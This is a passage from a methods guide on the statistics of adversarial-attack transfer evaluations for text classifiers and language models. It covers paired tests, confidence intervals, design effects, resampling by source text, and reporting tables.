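(b − c)²/(b + c) = 240²/256 = 225

Without a real drop, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is not a credible explanation. The formula needs counts, and using proportions instead would give 0.225. When few texts change, an exact calculation is safer, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, uses one when fewer than 25 texts change.

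An interval is more informative here, because nobody doubts that the drop is real. Score each text 1 if the target lost it, −1 if it recovered it and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.240 and the average squared score is 0.256, so the variance is 0.256 − 0.240² = 0.1984. The 95% interval is then

24.0 ± 1.96 × √(0.1984/1,000) × 100 = 24.0 ± 2.8 points

An evaluator who wrongly treats the two runs as separate samples would add the variances of the two accuracies, 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.336, and get ±3.6 points. This ignores that the target is more likely to get a perturbed text right if it got the clean version right. Miller corrects for this by subtracting twice the covariance of the two results, 2 × (0.632 − 0.88 × 0.64) = 0.1376, which brings the variance back to 0.1984. Without pairing, the evaluator would need 1.69 times as many texts for the same precision.

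Pairing matters more when the drop is small. Suppose the target gets 18 texts wrong only after perturbation and 3 wrong only before it, so its accuracy falls from 88.0% to 86.5%. The paired interval is 1.5 ± 0.9 points, which excludes zero. The interval for separate samples is 1.5 ± 2.9 points, which includes zero, so an evaluator who used it would probably report no detectable effect from the attack.

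The comparison with the random-change control is also paired. The attack broke 248 of the 660 correct answers and the control broke 40. If both broke the same 25 answers, the attack alone broke 223 and the control alone broke 15, and the difference is 31.5 ± 3.9 points. Readers need the overlap as well as the two totals to calculate the margin of error exactly.

### What a transfer matrix can resolve

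For a transfer rate p measured on n independent texts, the usual 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A rate of 40% on 500 texts, the sample size Yuan and colleagues used, has a margin of ±4.3 percentage points.

The difference between two cells of a matrix is less certain than the value of either cell. If two surrogates each supply 500 texts made from different originals, the interval for the difference between their rates is ±6.1 points, so the evaluator can't reliably distinguish a surrogate at 40% from one at 45%. Two targets that receive the same 500 texts are easier to compare because the evaluator can pair their answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to ±4.3 points.

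Even a true difference of 6.1 points would reach significance only about half the time with separate samples. The sample-size formula that Miller gives, adapted to two transfer rates near 40%, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.24)/δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. A difference of five points needs about 1,500 texts per surrogate, and 500 texts are enough only for differences of about 8.7 points. Card and colleagues also warn that significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the true difference.

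The smallest effects that Yuan and colleagues reported, one to two points for some mismatches between surrogate and target, would be undetectable in any single pair of cells. Yuan and colleagues averaged over many pairs of models, which reduces the noise, but by less than if the pairs were independent, because they share models and texts.

A large number of comparisons within a matrix also makes chance differences likely. Five models give 20 cells off the diagonal and 190 pairs of cells. Even if all the true rates were equal, nine or ten pairs on average would look significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), the language models Gemini and Grok classified the same 546 texts. Gemini alone was right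 on 17 and Grok alone on 6, which gives a p-value of 0.035. This was one of four tests, and after Holm's correction the p-value was 0.104, no longer significant.

The usual interval is also unreliable for small samples and for rates near zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If an attack fools the target on none of 100 texts, the usual interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, which they recommend as an alternative, runs from 0% to 3.7%. Wilson intervals are wide for the decision models that Lan and colleagues tested, because the sample was only 50 film-review sentences. Liquid D1's checked rate of 38.8% has an interval of roughly 26% to 53%, and AutoTrust's 24.5% has one of roughly 15% to 38%.

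### Several versions of one text

All these formulas assume that the texts are independent. Ten perturbed versions of one review are not, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect with a mathematics model and a benchmark whose problems are variants of templates. The standard deviation of the score between samples was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

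The design effect is the factor by which such grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of versions per text and ρ is the correlation between the results of two versions of the same text. Suppose 500 perturbed texts come from 50 reviews, with ten versions of each (m = 10) and ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 500 texts are as informative as 91 independent ones. The interval around a rate of 40% widens from ±4.3 to ±10.1 points.

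An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can resample by source text:

1. Draw 50 reviews at random from the 50, allowing repeats.
2. Each time a review comes up, include all its perturbed versions.
3. Recalculate the rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

The procedure also works for quantities whose sampling error has no simple formula, such as the ratio of transferred to direct success. For a matrix, each draw of reviews should be used in every cell computed from those reviews. An unusually easy sample raises the rates for all the targets together, so five high rates on the same texts are not independent confirmations.

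Resampling needs a reasonable number of sources. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. When 40 programming tasks came from two software projects, they contained it only 53% of the time. Most text datasets have hundreds of originals, but these can be related too, as when several reviews discuss the same film. Dror and colleagues left this kind of dependence as an open problem. If the dataset records the film, the evaluator can resample by film instead of by review.

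### Training runs

Testing on more texts doesn't remove the variation between copies of a model trained from different random starts. An interval that accounts only for variation among texts applies only to the two trained copies in the experiment. So a study needs to test several copies of each model to support a general claim that adversarial examples transfer well from LSTMs to BERT.

Suppose an evaluator trains five copies of the target from different random seeds and sends them the same perturbed texts. The transfer rates are 34%, 38%, 40%, 43% and 45%, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With only five runs, the 95% interval for the average over all possible runs is 40% ± 5.3 points.

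That interval is still too narrow for a claim about new texts. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeated runs on the same questions don't measure the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. The evaluator should resample texts and runs together. If the surrogate is also retrained, the evaluator has to attack each new copy. Five surrogates and five targets then give 25 rates from only ten training runs, so the evaluator should resample surrogates and targets separately rather than treat the 25 rates as independent. Attacks that use random search also need to be run several times.

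Nobody outside the company can retrain a hosted language model, so a result for one can only describe the version tested.

### Repeated answers from a language model

A language model can change many of its answers between runs even when its totals barely change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in a retest. Only 11 of the 18 verdicts were the same in both runs, so the model must have dropped four of its rejections and added three.

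Randomness in the target's answers affects some measures of an attack more than others. Suppose a target has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 texts correctly, independently on each attempt, and the perturbation has no effect. On average, 90 answers will change from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right. The expected accuracy drop is zero, but the attack success rate is 10% because it includes only the changes from right to wrong. The conditional transfer rate has the same flaw, so both rates need the control that resends unchanged texts.

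Collecting several answers per text and scoring the share that are correct reduces the noise. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers could cut it by two thirds at most, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to the measured difference between two language models than the choice of questions does. On a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models had to be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test with averaged answers.

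Ten answers to each of 500 texts still make a sample of 500, not 5,000, because the text is the unit of analysis. McNemar's test takes one result per text on each side of the comparison, so averaged answers need the paired interval, calculated from the difference for each text. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging, because it changes the target. Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

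### The counts to publish

Each text has four results: whether the surrogate and the target were right on its clean version, and whether each was right on its perturbed version. These give 16 possible combinations. Here are the counts for the worked example:

| Surrogate, clean → perturbed | Target right → right | Target right → wrong | Target wrong → right | Target wrong → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
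| Right → wrong | 412 | 248 | 8 | 52 |
| Right → right | 170 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong → wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Readers can use this table to calculate both models' accuracies, drops and attack success rates, as well as every version of the transfer rate. The 248 and the 8 in McNemar's test come from the column totals.

A paper should add a few more counts where they apply:

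- With three or more labels, the number of texts on which both models gave the same label, and the number on which the target's label changed.
- For the random-change control and the direct attack, the number of the target's correct answers that each broke, and how many of these the transferred attack also broke.
- Missing answers, as a separate outcome from wrong ones.
- Texts that readers judged invalid, split by whether the target's answer counted as right or wrong.
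- The number of source texts, versions per text and answers per version, with a separate table for each training run.

Resampling by source text requires the individual results. The simplest way to provide them is a file with one row per perturbed text, giving its source, its correct label and both models' labels before and after the attack. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) released similar data for a grammar test, with the raw scores of 19 models on every item, so anyone can recompute its figures without rerunning the models.
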